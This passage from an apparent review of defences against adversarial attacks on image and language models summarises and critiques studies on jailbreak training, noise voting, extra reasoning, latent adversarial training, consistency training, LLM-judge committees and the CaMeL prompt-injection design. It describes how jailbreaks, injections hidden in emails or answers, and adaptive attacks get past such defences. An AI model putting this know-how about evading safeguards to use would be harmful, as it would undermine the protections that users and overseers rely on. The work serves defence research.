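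The robust encoder also resisted perturbations made on the original CLIP, a test close to the attack on production systems. But that test used a budget of 4/255. Zhang and colleagues' identity attack rarely produced the chosen name at that budget anyway, and their main tests used 8/255. The robust encoders are also public, so an attacker could make perturbations on those instead.

Accuracy on unaltered images falls much more for some kinds of image than for others. Across 13 image collections that the encoder had not been fine-tuned on, average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 61.1% for the version trained at 4/255. On satellite images it fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. LLaVA also more often described objects that were not in the picture.

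Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, instead measure closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings. Their method passes a clean and an attacked version of each image through the same encoder and makes the two embeddings more similar by this measure. They report better robustness than earlier robust versions of CLIP under both targeted and untargeted attacks, with no loss in how well the embeddings preserve an image's meaning.

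However, cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding. For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, the maximum, although they are 5 units apart. Schlarmann and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier method, because assistants such as LLaVA use an embedding's length as well as its direction. Whether this harms Sim-CLIP in practice depends on how much the lengths change during training.

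### Training on images and text together

A robust encoder does not protect against harmful text. E²AT, called ProEAT in an earlier version of its paper, trains the language model and the projector, a small module that passes the encoder's output to the language model. In *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) paired 520 harmful questions with images perturbed by up to 8/255 and added GCG strings to the text. The model learns to refuse these combinations while also training on ordinary conversations.

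On a large collection of jailbreaks, E²AT cut the average attack success rate on LLaVA from 45.2% to 5.4%. Robust CLIP only reduced it to 43.8%, which is unsurprising because these jailbreaks rely on persuasive text or pictures of words rather than tiny pixel changes. With E²AT, ordinary accuracy rose from 54.5% to 57.7% on LLaVA but fell from 65.0% to 61.5% on another assistant, mPLUG-Owl2.

Lu and colleagues also ran three attacks that they call adaptive, and success rates fell from 68–100% to 2–8%. But all three are existing attacks, one of them the GCG method used in training, and the paper does not explain how they were adapted to E²AT. The paper also gives inconsistent success rates of 4%, 7% and 18% for one attack that puts harmful instructions in a picture, all for what appears to be the same LLaVA model, with 57.7% accuracy each time. The differences may come from separate training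 runs or reporting errors. The tests measure refusals and do not show whether the model would still recognise Roaccutane in an altered photograph.

### Noise and clustering

Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SmoothGuard*, adapt the idea of voting over random copies to assistants that write free text, whose answers rarely match word for word. SmoothGuard works as follows:

1. It makes nine copies of the image with random Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.1) and keeps the original as a tenth.
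2. The assistant answers the question for each image.
3. A text encoder turns the ten answers into embeddings, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into two groups.
4. SmoothGuard returns the answer closest to the centre of the larger group.

This defence needs no retraining, but the model has to answer every question ten times. On seven kinds of harmful request, it reduced the attack success rate from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL, where the attack had rarely worked even without the defence. Ordinary performance changed little on either model. In a smaller test, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the success rate from 58.8% to 30.9%. Raising the standard deviation to 0.3 reduced it to 25.8%, and adding more noise beyond that made little further difference.

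Su and colleagues tested one attack image for each model, prepared in advance without taking the noise into account, and they give no perturbation budget for it. An attacker could average gradients over noisy copies to look for an image that misleads most of them. If this worked, the larger group would contain the attacker's answers. Noise may be even less useful against misrecognition. Zhang and colleagues report that their altered photographs still work after common kinds of image degradation, and that even a screenshot of one can mislead a reverse image search.

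## What has been proposed to make defences steadier and broader?

Earlier sections covered training on several kinds of perturbation, updating a model when new attacks appear, and using more data and larger networks. Other proposals give a model more time to reason, change its training or architecture, or assume that attackers will mislead it and restrict what it can then do. Few of these have been tested against the kind of adaptive attack that exposed weaknesses in earlier defences.

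### Extra reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. An attack that works when a model answers immediately may fail if the model first uses these steps to compare the prompt with its rules.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computing time for reasoning would make them more robust, without adversarial training for the tasks. Robustness improved across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attack success rate approached zero. The models received the extra time regardless of the form of attack, so designers don't need to predict which perturbations an attacker will use, and the method could be much broader than adversarial training. But they found important exceptions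 where more reasoning did not help, and they also devised attacks on the reasoning itself, such as text that gets the model to stop thinking early.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, when they controlled how long the models reasoned. However, the benefit depends on the attacker not seeing the reasoning. When the steps were visible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely reason is that a longer text has more places to go wrong. If each step had a 1% chance of revealing a secret, ten steps would reveal it about 10% of the time and 100 steps about 63% of the time. Developers can hide the steps in a commercial product, but not in an open model that an attacker runs.

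*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) also questions how widely the original result applies, proposing that extra reasoning helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, the models that were already robust gained the most, and model size did not explain the difference. The hypothesis fits the results for altered photographs in the last section, where switching on Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning mode made the attack slightly more successful. If the image encoder has already made an acne medicine look like a prenatal supplement, the model's reasoning starts from that mistake.

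The paper proposes training or lightly fine-tuning the model on attacked data first, so that extra reasoning can build on that training. Extra reasoning therefore does not replace adversarial training, and the designer still has to choose which attacks to train on.

### Training against changes inside the model

Adversarial training is slow for text because an attacker has to search through separate words and characters. Latent adversarial training avoids that search by perturbing the numbers inside the network. Let h be the network's earlier layers and g the later ones. The goal is to find the weights that minimise the average of

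max L(g(h(x) + δ), y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works here because the perturbation δ can change by small amounts. Training on internal states could also protect against prompts that nobody has thought of, since many differently worded jailbreaks might produce similar states.

Mayank Singh and colleagues introduced latent adversarial training for image classifiers in 2019, and Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed it in 2024 as a defence against failures that developers had not foreseen. Later that year, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues developed a targeted version for chatbots, in which δ pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer and training teaches the model to refuse anyway. They reported better resistance to jailbreaks than a method that trains on GCG strings, with orders of magnitude less computation. But *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust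 to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested a model trained this way against people who could spread a request over several messages. These human attackers succeeded on most of the harmful requests they tried, although automated single-message attacks had rarely worked.

The main objection is that δ need not correspond to any real text, so the training may prepare the model for internal states that no prompt can produce and miss some that prompts do produce. FreeLB, an older, related method that perturbs only the word embeddings at the model's input, has had uneven results. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, tested it on Llama 3 with attacks that misspell or replace words. Compared with the undefended model, FreeLB raised accuracy under attack from 24.5% to 67.3% on a fact-checking task but lowered it from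 48.0% to 22.1% on a set of common-sense questions. Latent adversarial training may do better because it also perturbs deeper layers, where differently worded attacks may look more alike. However, the success of the human testers suggests that it still misses many of the states that real conversations produce.

### Removing the dominant component of a text

In many language models, the embeddings of the tokens in a sentence all point partly in the same direction, which reflects common words more than meaning. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, suspected that attackers exploit this shared direction, so they designed a module called PURE to remove it. If the rows of a table X are the embeddings and v is the direction along which they are longest overall, PURE replaces X with

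X − (Xv)vᵀ.

For two tokens with embeddings (5, 1) and (5, −1), v is (1, 0). PURE removes the 5 they share, leaving (0, 1) and (0, −1), and then combines these into one sentence embedding. The model trains on ordinary examples, with no attacks, and training takes only about 1.2 times as long as usual.

The table shows the accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018, at judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. TextFooler and PWWS replace words, and TextBugger also introduces typing errors.

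| Training | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 6.3% | 30.4% | 13.8% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 91.2% | 12.6% | 36.6% | 22.3% |
| PURE | 90.9% | 30.4% | 47.2% | 36.0% |

These gains are large for such a simple method, but part of them comes from randomness. PURE estimates v with a fast randomised method. When Wang and colleagues calculated v exactly, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5%. On a second task, recognising paraphrases, it fell from 17.2% to 3.9%, barely above the undefended model's 2.3%. On that task the exact version was also less accurate without an attack (75.8% against 82.2%), so it may simply have trained badly. But attacks like TextFooler rely on repeated queries to identify which words matter to the model, and random variation in its answers can make the results wrong.

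Wang and colleagues see the unpredictability as a benefit, and suggest that it also improves training. An attacker could respond by averaging the answers to repeated queries, but they didn't test this. The three attacks they did test date from 2018 to 2020. TextFooler is also a doubtful test of robustness, because Morris and colleagues found that its edits often change a text's meaning.

PURE helped newer kinds of model much less. On a small Qwen2.5 model, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1% and did not help against TextBugger. Removing the three largest components instead of one raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%, while removing five mostly lowered accuracy on unperturbed text. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger generative models spread the effect of a perturbation over several components.

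Abouzaid and colleagues reported much better results with the same technique on Llama 3, a larger generative model. Accuracy under attack on the fact-checking task rose from 24.5% to 76.3%. But accuracy without an attack also rose, from 51.8% to 81.7%, which means that much of the gain came from better fact-checking in general rather than from robustness. The attacks are also questionable, because on another task the undefended model was more accurate under attack (51.0%) than without it (44.0%).

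Abouzaid and colleagues then combined PURE with two detectors, which refuse a question if the model seems unsure of its answer. A small network chose which of the three to use for each question. The combination refused 81% of attacked fact-checking questions and had 89.4% accuracy on the rest, so it answered at most 19% of all the attacked questions correctly. Refusal may be a reasonable response to an attack, but someone who has only made a few typing errors still needs an answer. They left attacks on the whole combination to future work.

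### Answering alike when a prompt is misspelt or reworded

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a misspelled or reworded prompt as it would to the original. Most people who make such changes are not trying to mislead the model. The method resembles TRADES, but usually uses ordinary edits instead of searching for the most damaging ones.

Most versions compare the two answers as a whole. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, argue that this can hide serious mistakes, because a summary may stay almost the same but change one crucial number or name. Their method, S²R², splits both answers at punctuation marks, matches up segments with similar meanings, and measures how far each one has drifted. If dᵤ is the drift of segment u, the loss is

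the average of dᵤ + (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · dᵤ).

The second term is close to the largest drift when β is high. Suppose β is 10 and a summary has four segments. If each drifts by 0.14, the loss is about 0.42. If three drift by 0.02 and the fourth by 0.50, the average is the same but the loss is about 0.64, so training concentrates on the segment that changed most. S²R² fine-tunes the model through small added matrices and penalises large values in them, since large changes to the model might amplify the effect of a perturbation.

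Li and colleagues added typing errors and deletions, synonyms, or paraphrases to articles, then tested summaries of the edited articles. On news articles, they report an average quality loss of 0.12%, compared with 0.64% for SMART, an earlier method. That is a reduction of 81%. However, the three separate losses in their table average 0.26%. The reported 0.12% seems to come from letting improvements under some edits cancel losses under others. Without that cancelling, the reduction is about 60%. Both methods' losses are very small in either case.

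Results elsewhere were mixed. On a more demanding set of news summaries, S²R² lost more quality than SMART (1.9% against 1.3%). On medical papers, a small model trained with S²R² lost 32% of its quality under typing errors, compared with 5% for SMART, although the S²R² summaries changed much less in meaning. With a larger model on the same papers, S²R² lost less quality but its summaries changed more. Li and colleagues have not yet tested the segment loss and the penalty on the matrices separately, so it is unclear which helps.

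In *CDAE*, Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to sentence embeddings. They leave BERT unchanged and train a small network to give a sentence and its altered version similar embeddings. The network matched 98% of altered sentences to their originals when half of the important words were replaced by synonyms, and 47% when 90% of the important words were deleted. Stability is not always desirable when most of the important words are deleted, because the sentence's meaning can change. Heydari and colleagues accept this, and state that they are studying natural variation rather than deliberate attacks.

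Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, came closer to a deliberate attack. They searched for the edits that lowered accuracy most when made to the instruction that tells a model what to do with every example. One search misspelt words, so "classify" became "clahsify", and another swapped words for others, so "Evaluate the sentiment" became "Estimating the emotion". The table shows the average share of accuracy lost on three classification tasks with two models.

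| Defence | Misspelt words | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Choosing more probable words | 11.0% | 18.2% |
| Aligning internal representations | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Asking the model to repair the instruction | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| The same, with a model fine-tuned for repairs | 3.0% | 7.2% |

Aligning internal representations, a form of consistency training, reduced the average loss by about a third. Asking the model to repair the instruction up to five times needed no training and worked better overall. A model fine-tuned to make the repairs reduced the loss by 59%. Replacing unusual words with more probable ones increased the loss. Agrawal and colleagues appear to have tested every defence on the same altered instructions, so an attacker who searched for edits that survive the repair step might do better. In a system that faces prompt injections, the model making the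 repairs would also have to process the attacker's text.

Gains on ordinary errors don't reliably carry over to deliberate attacks. In this study, the untrained repairer removed about 80% of the loss from misspellings but only 28% from replaced words. Neither Li and colleagues nor Heydari and colleagues tested deliberate attacks. For images, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave almost no protection against chosen perturbations. Consistency training can help against attacks that appear in its training pairs. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to respond to a jailbreak prompt as they would to the plain request inside it, which made jailbreaks less successful. But this training requires example jailbreaks, so the method has the same difficulty with unfamiliar attacks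 as other forms of adversarial training.

### Activation functions with limited curvature

Robust accuracy peaked when the activation function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, as described in the section on adversarial training. Yu and colleagues also compared a function in this range with standard ones, using the same adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, the network with their function was 54.8% accurate, compared with 51.7% for GELU, the best standard function, and 51.4% for ReLU, the most common. Their function also gave the highest accuracy without an attack, 87.2%.

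They explain the result by how sharply the loss changes when the weights change, since networks in flatter regions of the loss tend to do better on new data. In a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, the second derivative of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight is

(w · σ′(z) · x)² + (f − y) · w · σ″(z) · x².

Here x is the input, z is the value entering the hidden unit, σ is the activation function, w is the weight from the unit to the output, and f − y is the prediction error. The curvature σ″ therefore has more influence when errors are large, as they often are in adversarial training. The measured loss was flattest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. But these measurements come from networks trained without attacks, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

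Another objection is that Yu and colleagues ran each setting once and chose the best of many settings for their own function, while the standard functions had no such tuning. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole 3-point gain, because repeated runs of PGD training in Pan's comparison differed by only about 0.1 points. AutoAttack is a suitable test here because the trained network is an ordinary one with usable gradients. In a separate timing test, training took about 18% longer with the new function than with ReLU. The new function improves adversarial training somewhat but doesn't broaden it, because the network still trains only on ℓ∞ perturbations.

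### Oscillatory predictive learning

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, make a bolder proposal. They replace ordinary network units with oscillators, each of which is a point on a circle. An oscillator x moves according to

x ← normalise( x + γ · [ Ωx + Proj(c + Σ Jx′) ] ),

where Ω rotates it at its own pace, c comes from the image, and J sets how strongly each neighbouring oscillator x′ pulls on it. Proj keeps only the part of the pull that moves x along the circle, γ is the step size, and "normalise" returns x to the circle. If a perturbation disturbs a few oscillators, their neighbours can pull them back. Before learning to classify images, the network also learns to predict one altered view of an image from another.

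On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the network averaged 76.6% accuracy over five training runs under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. Without the prediction stage, accuracy was 65.0%. An ordinary network had less than 1%, with or without that stage. The network's training included no attacked images, and Habibi and colleagues estimate that it took 358 times less computation than training Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

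There are strong reasons to doubt the 76.6%. Perturbations made on an ordinary network, without access to the oscillators, reduced accuracy to 70.6%. A black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Comparing the networks by their lowest accuracies reduces the prediction stage's benefit from 11.7 points to 5.6, because the version without this stage did not show the warning sign. The version of AutoAttack for randomised models also contains only the two improved forms of PGD and leaves out Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

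Habibi and colleagues reply that accuracy fell steadily as PGD took more steps, and was 81.8% under Square Attack, which they ran separately. They accept that the transfer result means stronger adaptive attacks might lower robust accuracy further. Their comparison with DiffPure does not support their case, because it uses an early figure for DiffPure that was later lowered by better attacks.

The protection is also very sensitive to the design. When the oscillators moved on a sphere in four dimensions instead of a circle, ordinary accuracy rose to 92.1% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Using five update steps instead of three lowered robust accuracy to 54.1%, and halving the first stage of training lowered it to 69.6%. Habibi and colleagues have no theory that predicts which settings will work.

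### Committees of different models

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of others, and an attacker can hide text in an answer to raise its grade. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) developed an attack that succeeded 73.8% of the time on one small model, Gemma-3-4B. When seven models of different designs voted on the grade, the success rate fell to 19.3%.

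Voting works best if the models make mistakes independently. Seven independent models that are each right 70% of the time would produce the right majority verdict 87% of the time. But Maloyan also found that up to 62.6% of successful attacks on one open model worked on another, so the mistakes are far from independent. An attacker who optimised one text against all seven models might succeed considerably more often. The committee also needs seven times as many model runs as a single model.

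### Limiting what a misled model can do

Some designs accept that attackers will sometimes mislead the model and try to prevent harmful consequences. CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, is the best-known example for AI agents. They described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works as follows:

1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
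2. A second language model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and extracts whatever the program needs. It cannot use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks those records against a security policy. If the action would break the policy, it stops or asks the user.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send meeting notes to a colleague whose address is in the notes. An injection in the notes cannot add a step such as deleting files, because the program was written before the notes were read. It could still supply a false address, but the software records that the address came from untrusted text and can ask the user to confirm it.

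This protection does not depend on recognising an attack, so new wording or a better search gives the attacker little advantage. Nasr and colleagues therefore left such designs out of *The Attacker Moves Second*. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. CaMeL cannot complete some tasks because the agent has to read a document before it knows what to do next.

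The guarantee also covers only actions and the flow of data. An injection can still make the second model write a misleading summary, and CaMeL does not defend against jailbreaks by the user. Somebody has to write the policies, and users who are asked for confirmation too often may approve requests without reading them. Debenedetti and colleagues accept these limits and suggest combining CaMeL with other defences.

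Maloyan proposes lighter restrictions for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The software permits only tools listed for the current session, signs each call so that nobody can alter it, and runs agent-written code in an isolated environment. In 847 test scenarios, these and some smaller measures reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4%. Checking a call takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. But a signature shows only that a call is genuine, not that the user wanted it, so an injection that misuses a permitted tool could pass the check.

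### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Evidence of stability | Breadth | Adaptive testing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reasoning | Gains on several model families, but reversed when attackers see the reasoning | Potentially wide; weak where the model is not already robust | Some attacks aimed at the reasoning | More computation for every answer |
| Latent adversarial training | Good against automated attacks; people using several messages usually succeeded | Intended to be wide; FreeLB's results were uneven | Human testers | Extra training, but far less than searching for text attacks |
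| PURE | Part of the gain depends on randomness | Word and character edits; little gain on Qwen2.5 | None | About 1.2 times the training time |
| Consistency training and repair | Mixed results across datasets | Ordinary errors, plus any attacks used in training | Little; Agrawal and colleagues searched for damaging edits | Fine-tuning, or extra model runs for repairs |
| Limited curvature | Similar pattern across datasets and training methods, with one run per setting | The perturbations used in training | AutoAttack, which suits this kind of network | Adversarial training, plus about 18% more time |
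| Oscillatory predictive learning | Steady across five runs, but collapses when the design changes | Small changes in two norms, and common image faults | Incomplete; a transfer attack beat the main test | Cheap training; lower ordinary accuracy than the best robust networks |
| Committees | Large drop in attack success for one weak model | Attacks on models that grade answers | No attack known to target all members at once | One run per member |
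| CaMeL | Protection enforced by ordinary software | Harmful actions and data leaks by agents, however the attacker words the injection | Left out of the largest re-test because the attack could not work | 77% of tasks completed instead of 84%; nearly three times the tokens |
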